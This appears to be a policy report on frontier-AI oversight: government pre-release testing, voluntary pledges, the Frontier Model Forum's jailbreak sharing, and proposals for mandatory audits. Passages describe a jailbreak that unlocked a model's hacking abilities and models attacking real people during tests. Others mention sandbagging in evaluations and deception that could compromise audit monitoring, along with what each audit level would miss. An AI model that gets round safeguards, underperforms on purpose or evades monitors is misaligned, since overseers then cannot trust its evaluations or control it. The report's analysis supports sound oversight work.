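In a filing on 29 April, Microsoft asked the department to remove "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" from the January 2024 proposal and keep only the more useful ones, according to Friedman (2024), in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*. Inside Cybersecurity's *Cloud service providers argue for ‘risk-based approach’ to prevent abuse* reports that Microsoft and Google Cloud had earlier asked the department to walk back the identity checks, apparently in a 2021 round of comments, arguing that their existing measures were enough.

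The filing is compatible with the blueprint, though it can easily be read as a retreat. In 2023 Microsoft wanted customer checks mainly for sensitive uses of highly capable models, whereas the department proposed to collect data on every customer, including people on free trials, and to verify all the foreign ones. A company could sincerely support the narrow version and oppose the broad one. Still, Microsoft did ask for less once officials had drafted a specific requirement.

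The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) went further, calling know-your-customer rules costly and ineffective. It wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order itself. *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman, 2024) reported that the department received nearly 500 comments, including one from Amazon's cloud business about security problems.

The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. Its AI provisions had lost their basis that January, when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order. The identity checks rest on an order Trump himself issued in 2021.

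This proposal is easily confused with two others from the same bureau. The first, from September 2024, was the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), which also covered large computing clusters. The second was a final rule to replace parts of the January 2025 framework for exporting advanced AI technology. The bureau withdrew the rule in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

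The blueprint and Smith's testimony are good evidence of what Microsoft was prepared to support in 2023, but it is unclear whether the company still holds that position. Its April 2024 filing complained about the scope of customer checks, which a company could do while still wanting licences. In 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed a standards body for AI, but such a body could write standards without licensing data centres.

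## What testing access did companies promise governments, and what did governments get?

Licences like those Microsoft proposed require a law, but a company can let a government test its models as soon as the two agree. Morrison reported in the New Statesman that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, told London Tech Week in June 2023 that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models. Companies made broader promises at the White House in July 2023, at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and in Seoul in May 2024.

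### The White House pledges

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the first as a commitment to "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The companies promised to test all major public releases this way, draw on independent experts, and pay particular attention to weapons, hacking, models that copy themselves, and social harms such as discrimination. They also promised to publish reports on these releases, including the results of adversarial testing.

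The administration's fact sheet was a little stronger than the commitments. In the copy held in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the companies promise internal and external testing of their systems "before their release", but the testing commitment does not include those words. The introduction to the commitments mentions a duty to make products safe before the public gets them, so the companies very likely understood the intention. Still, a company that brought in outside testers a week after a launch could argue that it had kept the commitment as written.

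Neither document assigns testing to a government. A company could satisfy the first commitment with experts it chose and paid. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* noted at the time that the pledges did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The scope is also ambiguous. The testing commitment applies only to generative models that are more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the commitment covers nearly every flagship model since. If the threshold rises as the best models improve, the commitment would never apply to a company whose new models are always weaker than the best existing one. The second reading would have suited Meta, whose open models were then weaker than GPT-4.

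The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the companies' public conduct against all eight commitments and found an average score of 52%.

### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley Park

Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On its second day, ten countries and the European Union discussed testing with ten companies and laboratories: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. China did not attend this session.

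In the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023), participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating to test the next generation of models. Governments recognised that they had an increasing role in seeing that outside evaluations took place, and wrote that these tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". The participants closed with a "shared ambition" to work together on putting the outcomes into practice. No company undertook to give any government a model, and nobody set a number of days, although journalists later described the outcome as a promise by developers to open their models to governments before release.

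The statement also makes each government responsible for seeing that models "developed within their countries" are tested, in collaboration with others "as appropriate". On a strict reading, this made American models mainly the US government's responsibility, and Britain would test them by invitation. The governments added that countries where a model is in use remain responsible for protecting their own citizens, which gave Britain some basis for asking to test American models.

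In its press release, the UK Government described a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies. The government also launched UK AISI, whose first job was to prepare tests in time for the models due in 2024.

### Who gave Britain access in 2024

UK AISI reported on 5 February 2024 that it had begun testing models before deployment. That month the Financial Times found that Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the institute to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. The question about timing was reasonable, since a company can't plan a launch without knowing how long testing will take. No policy stopped a company from releasing a model that testers had found risky.

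In late April, Politico reported that three of the four major developers had yet to give the institute access before release. Four people close to the matter told it that OpenAI and Meta, both about to release new models, had not done so. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* said the companies had "agreed" to give this access. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* called it "requested" access, which fits the Bletchley text better. If Britain had only requested access, the companies had not broken a published promise, although Sunak's announcement in June 2023 had given the public reason to expect more from two of the three.

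Meta's Nick Clegg told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction, and that Meta's principal relationship was with the US institute. His objection has some force, because ten governments that each wanted a month with a model could delay its release for most of a year if they tested in turn. But they could also test at the same time or share their results, as the governments at Bletchley had planned to do where it was safe.

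Outsiders could not easily check Politico's report because companies keep unreleased models secret. One AI policy commentator wrote that people at the institute and at one company had privately called the report very wrong and said that Google DeepMind was not the only developer sharing models early.

UK AISI had tested 16 models by November 2024 (Hersey, 2024, *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*), but the total does not show how many of them it saw before release. In *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year*, AISI named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it on testing their most advanced models. Access therefore seems to have improved after the spring, or to have been better than Politico's sources knew. The institute still had no statutory powers, and officials told Hersey that the promised legislation would make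 it easier to work with more companies.

### Seoul and the American agreements

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024 at a second summit, in Seoul. Computer Weekly asked the British technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the trouble over access, and when it would push for mandatory ones. The ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

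AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) sets out three outcomes: companies should manage the risks of their frontier models, be accountable for doing so, and be open about how they do it. Companies should also consider the results of outside evaluations as appropriate, and the text lists their home governments as possible evaluators. This testing provision is no firmer than Bletchley's. The Seoul text is stronger on consequences, because the companies committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

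The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists more organisations that had joined the commitments by February 2025. That month, OpenAI reported on its progress in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). It said it still stood by the voluntary commitments it had made at both the Bletchley and Seoul summits, so OpenAI, at least, treated the Bletchley statement as a commitment.

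In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute (renamed CAISI the following year), though no statute required them to. The institute announced that it would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release, and would work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements. This was more specific than anything in the summit texts because it named the tester and the companies. The announcement did not specify how many days the institute would have, whether the companies would switch off any safeguards for the tests, who would approve publication, or how either side could end the arrangement. Parties often choose a memorandum of understanding when they do not want a court to enforce it, so these agreements probably fall between a pledge and a contract.

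Safeguards affect what a test can show. A company can train a model to refuse requests for help with hacking and add filters that block such requests. A tester who works with these safeguards in place learns how well the product resists misuse. To learn what someone could do after getting around them, the tester needs a version without them.

### Mythos and the executive order of June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it withheld from the public because it feared people could use it to find and exploit security flaws in networks worldwide. UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network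 attack, finishing it in three of ten attempts. Security experts widely cited the findings. This is probably the strongest example in favor of voluntary testing, since a government body with no stake in the product quickly told the public something useful about it.

According to *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models* (Gold, 2026), the Trump administration had mostly left AI companies alone until Mythos appeared. In May, NIST, CAISI's parent body, announced that major technology companies would share unreleased models for national security and public safety tests. By early June, the announcement had disappeared from the Commerce Department's website.

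Trump signed an executive order on the subject on 2 June. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design an arrangement with the following parts:

1. Agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
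2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on is covered.
3. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

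Every step that involves a developer is voluntary, and the order bars using this section to create any mandatory licence or advance approval for AI models. The period is "up to" thirty days, so a company that offered three would still meet the terms. The test covers only hacking, so posing the biological risks that Amodei described to the Senate in 2023 would not bring a model under the arrangement. Because the tests are classified, the public may never know whether a company with a covered model declined to take part.

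An earlier draft had allowed the government up to 90 days. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, some industry officials had pushed for 14. The White House postponed the original signing ceremony hours before it was due to start, when some invited executives were already on their way. Gold's industry sources said that many companies wanted a shorter period because models were developing so fast. The concern had some basis, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 less than three months after the government suspended Mythos 5, and a 90-day test could have lasted about as long as the interval between two versions. Still, the companies were bargaining over a time limit on testing that they would have remained free to refuse.

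After Trump signed the shorter version, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called it "an important step forward", and Microsoft's Brad Smith also welcomed it. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* reported that David Sacks, an investor and Trump adviser who had opposed the draft, called the change to 30 days "a game changer" that would let companies comply without delaying releases. Sacks also said everyone in the discussions he took part in had agreed that the order would apply only to models with a meaningful leap in hacking ability, such as Mythos, and not to "incremental version numbers". The order contains no such exception, but the NSA's director could create one by setting a high threshold.

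The Trump administration finished its framework for testing AI models in August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. It had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his government stopped the use of Fable 5, a model already on the market. Fable 5 was a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with extra guardrails to make it suitable for the public. A "trusted partner" had told the government that it had found a jailbreak, a way around the guardrails, that gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos 5. CNN identified the partner as Amazon, according to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026).

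On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. The department used its power to control exports rather than an AI safety law. American export rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even when that person is in the United States, which explains why the order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Zambian Observer's *US Government Export Controls Force Anthropic to Block Advanced AI Models Worldwide* reported that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer worldwide and left its other Claude models running. The company presumably had no quick way to sort its users by nationality.

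Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding, saying that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses. If so, the government had singled out one company for a common problem. Outsiders could not judge this because the risks that Anthropic and officials then worked on remained undisclosed. The two sides were also in court in a separate case over the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk", which followed a dispute about guardrails on classified military systems.

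Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that certain trusted partners could use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The order of 2 June had disclaimed any power to require approval before release, but the government used export controls to gain a very similar power after release.

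The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, and OpenAI agreed and delayed the full launch. The request had no reported legal force, but OpenAI may not have felt entirely free to refuse, because the government had just shut down a competitor's model. OpenAI said that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. OpenAI complained of an "undefined federal process" in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and asked for a federal testing framework instead.

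Export control is poorly suited to this purpose because it depends on who uses a model and where. If the company could separate American customers from foreign ones, an order of this kind would leave Americans free to exploit the same jailbreak. It can also prevent a company from keeping an agreement with a foreign tester. Most staff at UK AISI are foreign nationals under American law, so a ban worded like the one of 12 June would seem to cover them, whatever Anthropic had promised the institute.

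### The model Britain did not get

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, the Financial Times reported. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, comparable American organisations did get access, and British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist to align with the Trump administration. Anthropic gave no public explanation. The Financial Times said this was the first time a company had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, which seems to conflict with Politico's 2024 report.

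The British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A spokesperson said the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 that month, after months of talks, but did not have access to Mythos 5.1 either.

Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos 5.1 may not reflect a general policy. The version number suggests an incremental update, which Sacks thought the American order should exclude, and Anthropic may have reasoned the same way. The institute had also recently embarrassed the companies. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reported in August that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during the institute's tests. There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld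 the model for this reason, but a tester that depends on companies for access to new models has an incentive to soften its reports about them.

The American institute had stopped publishing research, had no permanent head and had recently changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its budget of $10 million a year was about an eighth of UK AISI's. Two former officials said that the government had asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the institute more influence and money, while critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings. By August members of Congress were asking why it no longer published its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

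### What a right of entry would add

When Anthropic did not send Mythos 5.1, British officials had nothing to enforce and could not seek a warrant, as American officials can when a chemical plant turns inspectors away. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the news by writing that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer their models "has no teeth".

Even when a company sends a model, testers who cannot demand the company's internal records may not learn that its staff are using a stronger model, or that employees found the same danger months earlier and decided to go ahead. An inspector could ask for those records and question the people who approved the release.

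OpenAI has since written that AI's role in speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments", and has called for mandatory national regulation. A law of this kind could give American officials the right of access they now lack, but British officials would still need the US government's consent to inspect an American company.

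## Is the Frontier Model Forum a substitute for outside inspection?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they made their pledges to the White House. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Forum is a non-profit through which these companies develop common safety practices and warn each other of dangers. It doesn't inspect its members, and its published documents give it no power to do so. But it circulates safety information that companies might not give to a government, and it has published advice on how outsiders should test its members' models.

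### Who belongs and who pays

The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the American tax category for business associations such as chambers of commerce. Such associations may lobby, but the Forum's *Our mission* page states that it does not. Members' fees fund it. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $2 million in FY 2024 and $3 million in FY 2025, less than a third of CAISI's annual budget. The report gives no staff count, but this income could not pay for many people able to test a frontier model.

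A board with one representative from each member company oversees the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, so an inspectorate governed this way would answer to the companies it inspected. Most of the representatives work on policy or public affairs. The founders had planned an advisory board with people from a range of backgrounds, according to the Forum's *Our purpose*, but the annual report lists only the six company representatives.

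TechCentral describes xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum, which is true if one excludes Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. xAI's models are probably capable enough for it to join. According to Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the founders first defined a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models. The Forum now requires only that a model outperform every other model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months.

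The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page also asks applicants to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for managing them, and show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. They must support third-party evaluations and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years. The page describes no procedure for checking that a member still meets these conditions after joining, or for expelling one that doesn't.

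### Guidance and grants

Most of what the Forum publishes is guidance, often on questions that an inspector would also face. In March 2025, for example, it proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: public, restricted to trusted experts, and internal to the company. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of what a model got right could help someone make a weapon. But the proposal reflected the thinking of the member companies, which also have commercial reasons for secrecy.

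The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million research fund that its four founding companies set up with philanthropic donors. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grantee, SecureBio, built a test of 322 questions, many with photographs or microscope images, that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot virus experiments. The Forum reports that regulators and academic researchers can use the test as well as companies. The test may be the Forum's most useful contribution to outside evaluation, because government institutes can run it on any model they can access.

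### What happens to a shared jailbreak

In March 2025, all the member companies signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks; threats, such as signs that someone is trying to steal a model; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or to act autonomously.

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* mentions two early trials. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on misuse of its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. Suppose Anthropic now finds another jailbreak, one that also works on competitors' models, and has not published it.

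1. Anthropic decides whether to share the jailbreak. The agreement is voluntary, so it can keep the finding to itself.
2. If it shares, the finding goes through a private channel to researchers at other member companies. Anthropic can send the prompts themselves as well as a description. xAI gets nothing.
3. The recipients may use the information only for listed purposes, all of them related to safety and security. Google could test Gemini with the jailbreak and repair its safeguards, but it could not use the finding to sell Gemini to Anthropic's customers.
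4. The finding stays confidential. The channel does not currently include governments, although Anthropic could tell CAISI separately.

The public might eventually learn that members had exchanged some jailbreaks, but not who found them, how many there were, or whether every company fixed the problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared "jailbreak repositories" and other material, but gave no numbers. Both trials that outsiders can identify concerned work the companies had published themselves. The full text of the agreement is not public either, as a participant in the online discussion *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* pointed out, so it is unclear whether or how anyone would enforce it.

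The Fable 5 jailbreak was this kind of information, and the two companies involved, Amazon and Anthropic, are both Forum members. TechCentral reports that, by Anthropic's account, Amazon's researchers simply asked the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. It is not publicly known whether Amazon used the Forum's channel.

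The Forum has since released a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, assessors give a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four measures: how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak scores zero on the first measure if it gives an attacker nothing that existing models or tools don't already offer. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that other public models had similar weaknesses, which was very close to claiming that the jailbreak deserved a zero on that measure.

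A common scale could shorten the next dispute of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes version 1.0 as preliminary and invites comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum has not yet established whether different assessors would give the same jailbreak similar ratings. The scale also does not specify who does the rating when a company and its critics disagree.

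### What the Forum recommends on outside assessors

A Frontier Model Forum technical report on third-party assessments describes how member companies use, or might use, outside assessors. According to the report, outside assessment is most valuable when a model is near or past a threshold for dangerous capabilities, or when a company is trying a new kind of safeguard. Outside assessors may also help with specialised or classified subjects on which the company lacks data or expertise.

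The report distinguishes three functions. The table applies them to the earlier example of a company that has promised safeguards against hacking.

| Function | What the assessor would do | What the assessor would need |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Rerun the company's hacking tests, check that they measure real hacking ability, or review the reasoning that led from the results to the release decision | Records of the tests and their results; for reruns, a nearly identical version of the model |
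| Robustness | Design new hacking tests, or attack the safeguards as a criminal would | More extensive use of the model, sometimes a version with less safety training |
| Supplementation | Help the company to build tests that its own staff lack the skill or time to build | Enough background on the system to do the work, under confidentiality rules |

Confirmation comes closest to an audit, especially when the assessor reviews the company's whole argument that a model is safe. The Forum recognises that such reviews have a serious weakness, because documents describe how a system is meant to work, which may differ from how it does work. An assessor who only reads documents could approve a safeguard that nobody had switched on. The Forum's report does not cover broader auditing or checks on whether a company obeys the law.

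The Forum recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary" and protecting training data and the model file. This is a sensible precaution, since a company can't recall a stolen model file. But the company decides what information is necessary. Under the nuclear and chemical treaties, by contrast, a plant's operator may protect some secrets but does not set the scope of the inspection.

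The report also leaves most other decisions to the company, including whether to bring in an assessor, which one, at what stage, and for which of the three functions. The Forum says that sufficiently independent employees could carry out some of the open-ended testing. The report neither recommends that assessors be free to publish what they find nor sets out what a company should do if an assessor concludes that a model is unsafe to release.

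The Forum's reasons for this flexibility are that few organisations can do such work well and that, without technical standards for testing frontier models, results from different assessors are hard to compare. A rigid requirement might therefore produce many poor assessments. These are reasons to be careful about what a law demands of assessors, but weaker reasons to let a company choose not to use any.

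### The powers it lacks

Suppose a member of the Forum skipped the hacking tests it had promised and released its model anyway. The Forum might not find out, because it relies on what members choose to tell it. Its published documents give it no right to enter the company's offices, demand the test records or compel answers from staff. They also provide no way to publish a finding against the member's will and no penalty for the broken promise.

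The unpublished agreement may contain penalties for misusing shared information. Such penalties would protect the company that shared the information, but would do little to help the public learn whether a member had kept its commitments.

The case for the Forum rests on speed, expertise and candour. At its announcement, OpenAI's Anna Makanju said it was "well positioned to act quickly" (quoted in Lucariello, 2023, *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development*). Its record on speed is mixed. The companies took 20 months to sign an information-sharing agreement, and three years on, the Forum was still exploring how to extend it to governments, although its founding mandate had included them. This is probably faster than a treaty would have been, but it is not fast for a field in which Anthropic replaced a model within three months.

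The argument from expertise is stronger. Reports sent through the Forum's channel go to the people who build the safeguards on the most widely used models, and they can start fixing those safeguards immediately. A government office would have to pass the reports on to the same people.

The best argument for a private channel is that companies will speak more candidly in it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that companies will share less if they fear that doing so could lead to penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. A company that suspects its new safeguard is failing might well be more willing to ask a competitor's researchers about it than to tell a regulator. An inspectorate would not remove the need for such a channel, and could damage it by treating everything said there as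 evidence.

The same secrecy makes the Forum a poor substitute for inspection, because the work that is useful to the companies is the work outsiders learn least about. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, has criticised voluntary, company-led processes in general, arguing that international standards bodies in banking and finance worked because countries or firms that ignored them faced consequences. Without consequences, he said, the outcome is "only a suggestion, not a standard". He also warned that a process limited to the companies gives governments "cover to appear to be doing something", TechCentral reported. If he is right, the Forum could delay legislation even if nobody intends it to.

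### Whether it claims to replace regulation

The Forum has not claimed that it can replace regulation. At its launch, it called itself "one vehicle" for safety work and presented that work as building on what governments had already done. Its 2026 brief describes voluntary information sharing and legally required incident reporting as separate tools that can operate side by side. Incident reports go to a public authority for use in oversight, and the brief does not assign that purpose to the Forum's own information-sharing channel.

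The Frontier Model Forum can still influence governments through its advice. It has sent comments to the US government on testing standards and on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. In the 2026 brief, it asked that companies with a duty to report incidents have a say in defining them, and that taking part in a sharing scheme not by itself create a duty to report. Both requests have a practical basis. A vague definition, for example, would lead companies to send officials too many trivial reports. But the requests would also give companies more control over what the authorities learn.

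Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, told a House subcommittee in June that he would not advocate specific policies. But he then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, because this would be "faster and more effective than standing up new institutions from scratch". He was discussing how to pass on warnings about cyber threats, and did not address inspection. A legislator who wanted to leave oversight to the industry could easily stretch his argument to cover inspection too.

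Some of the Forum's founders seem to want more than it provides. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a separate standards body, modelled on the organisation that oversees American brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

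## What reasons do companies give for and against mandatory outside audits?

The Frontier Model Forum lets its members decide whether to bring in an outside assessor, a choice that a legal duty would take away. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. It received more than 1,400 comments, including some from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of some high-risk systems, in certain cases both before and after release. Some agencies would have needed new legal powers to do this.

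Anthropic made its own case for outside checks the same week, in *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024). It wanted independent bodies to test models and "audit company testing procedures", so its proposal combined evaluations with part of an audit. Anthropic expected some form of third-party testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but thought it was not yet obvious what the tests should be. It had been more definite in June 2023, when it urged NTIA in *Charting a path to AI accountability* to require outside red-teaming before companies release advanced systems.

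### The case for a duty

Anthropic had already promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to test its models and deploy only those that passed, but it considered this insufficient because a single private company makes all the decisions. Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI for seven years, mostly on policy, described the same problem in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). He said companies were working out the norms by themselves, with "no one forcing them to work with third-party experts".

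Brundage now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to distrust self-assessment: a company's staff may share the same blind spots, and the company that decides whether a model is too risky also profits from releasing it. There is decent evidence for the first reason. Government testers in Britain and the United States have found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But those tests were voluntary, so they show that outside testers are useful, not that the law needs to require them.

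The evidence for the second reason comes from other industries. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify itself. They also cite Enron and Wirecard, which collapsed in accounting scandals despite having outside auditors. An auditor who depends on a few large clients for income has a conflict of interest too. OpenAI's 2026 proposal would not remove this conflict. According to longform.social, OpenAI wrote that large developers "should annually retain an independent third party" to audit their compliance, which appears to let each company hire its own auditor.

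Anthropic also wanted testing to apply to everyone who develops frontier systems. If one company spends three months checking its safeguards while a competitor makes the same safety claims without checking anything, customers can't tell the difference, and the careless company reaches the market first. The careful company can't solve this problem by volunteering for more audits, so the argument supports a legal duty rather than a voluntary one. The argument rests mostly on reasoning, since nobody has measured how much business careful companies lose this way. A common rule would also have benefited Anthropic, which was already paying for many of the tests.

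Another reason for outside audits is that people who rely on AI need some assurance about it. NTIA wanted buyers to know what they were buying, and Anthropic argued in *An AI Policy Tool for Today* that independent validation would increase public trust. Brundage and colleagues write that some insurers have begun to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies, partly because they have too little information to price the risk.

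This is a good argument for audits but a weaker one for making them compulsory. A hospital that wants an audited model can require one in its contract, and private certification of consumer products has spread where buyers avoid uncertified goods. Market pressure works less well when the people at risk aren't customers, as when a leaked model helps someone make a weapon. It also has little effect on a developer such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., which is not currently focused on sales.

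### What an auditor would have to see

The companies themselves have written little about what an auditor would do day to day. Brundage and colleagues provide much of that detail. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on "deep, secure access to non-public information".

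They want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate finding about one model can be misleading. The flagship product may be well protected while staff use a more capable internal model with fewer restrictions. Someone may loosen a filter the week after the auditor leaves. The public interface may be secure while the servers that hold the model file are not.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for rating how much confidence an audit justifies. They give rough cost estimates, which they describe as very uncertain.

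| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor sees | What could still escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; its written reasoning; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internal workings, with all safeguards removable; samples of training logs and data; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff across departments | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
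| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full; all training data; any process or decision; continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced site visits | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

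They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible, although both might become possible in 2027 with enough investment. They suggest that AAL-4, which would come close to an inspection under the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, could one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

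Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would probably get more work if audits became compulsory, so the recommendations should be read with some caution. This matters less for the table, where the authors are frank about what each level would miss.

### Can this model help someone make a pathogen?

Suppose a company claims that its new model cannot help anyone to make a dangerous pathogen, and an auditor has to check.

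With model access alone, the auditor uses the product as a customer would. It sends 300 requests for dangerous help, and the model refuses them all. If 1 percent of such requests succeeded, the chance of 300 independent attempts all failing would be 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5 percent, so the auditor can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 percent. But an attacker who can send thousands of requests, or word them better, might still succeed. More importantly, a refusal looks the same whether the model lacks the knowledge or withholds it. The auditor can report that the safeguards held up against these attempts, which is different from what the company claimed.

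The company now switches its filters off and supplies a version that it has not trained to refuse. Biologists ask this version detailed technical questions and judge the answers. If the answers are good, the claim that the model can't help is false. The company could then make the narrower claim that its safeguards keep customers from using the ability, but a thief who took the model file could run it without them. If the answers are bad, the auditor has much better evidence that the model can't help. Even then, the biologists may have failed to get the model's best answers, or the model may have done badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

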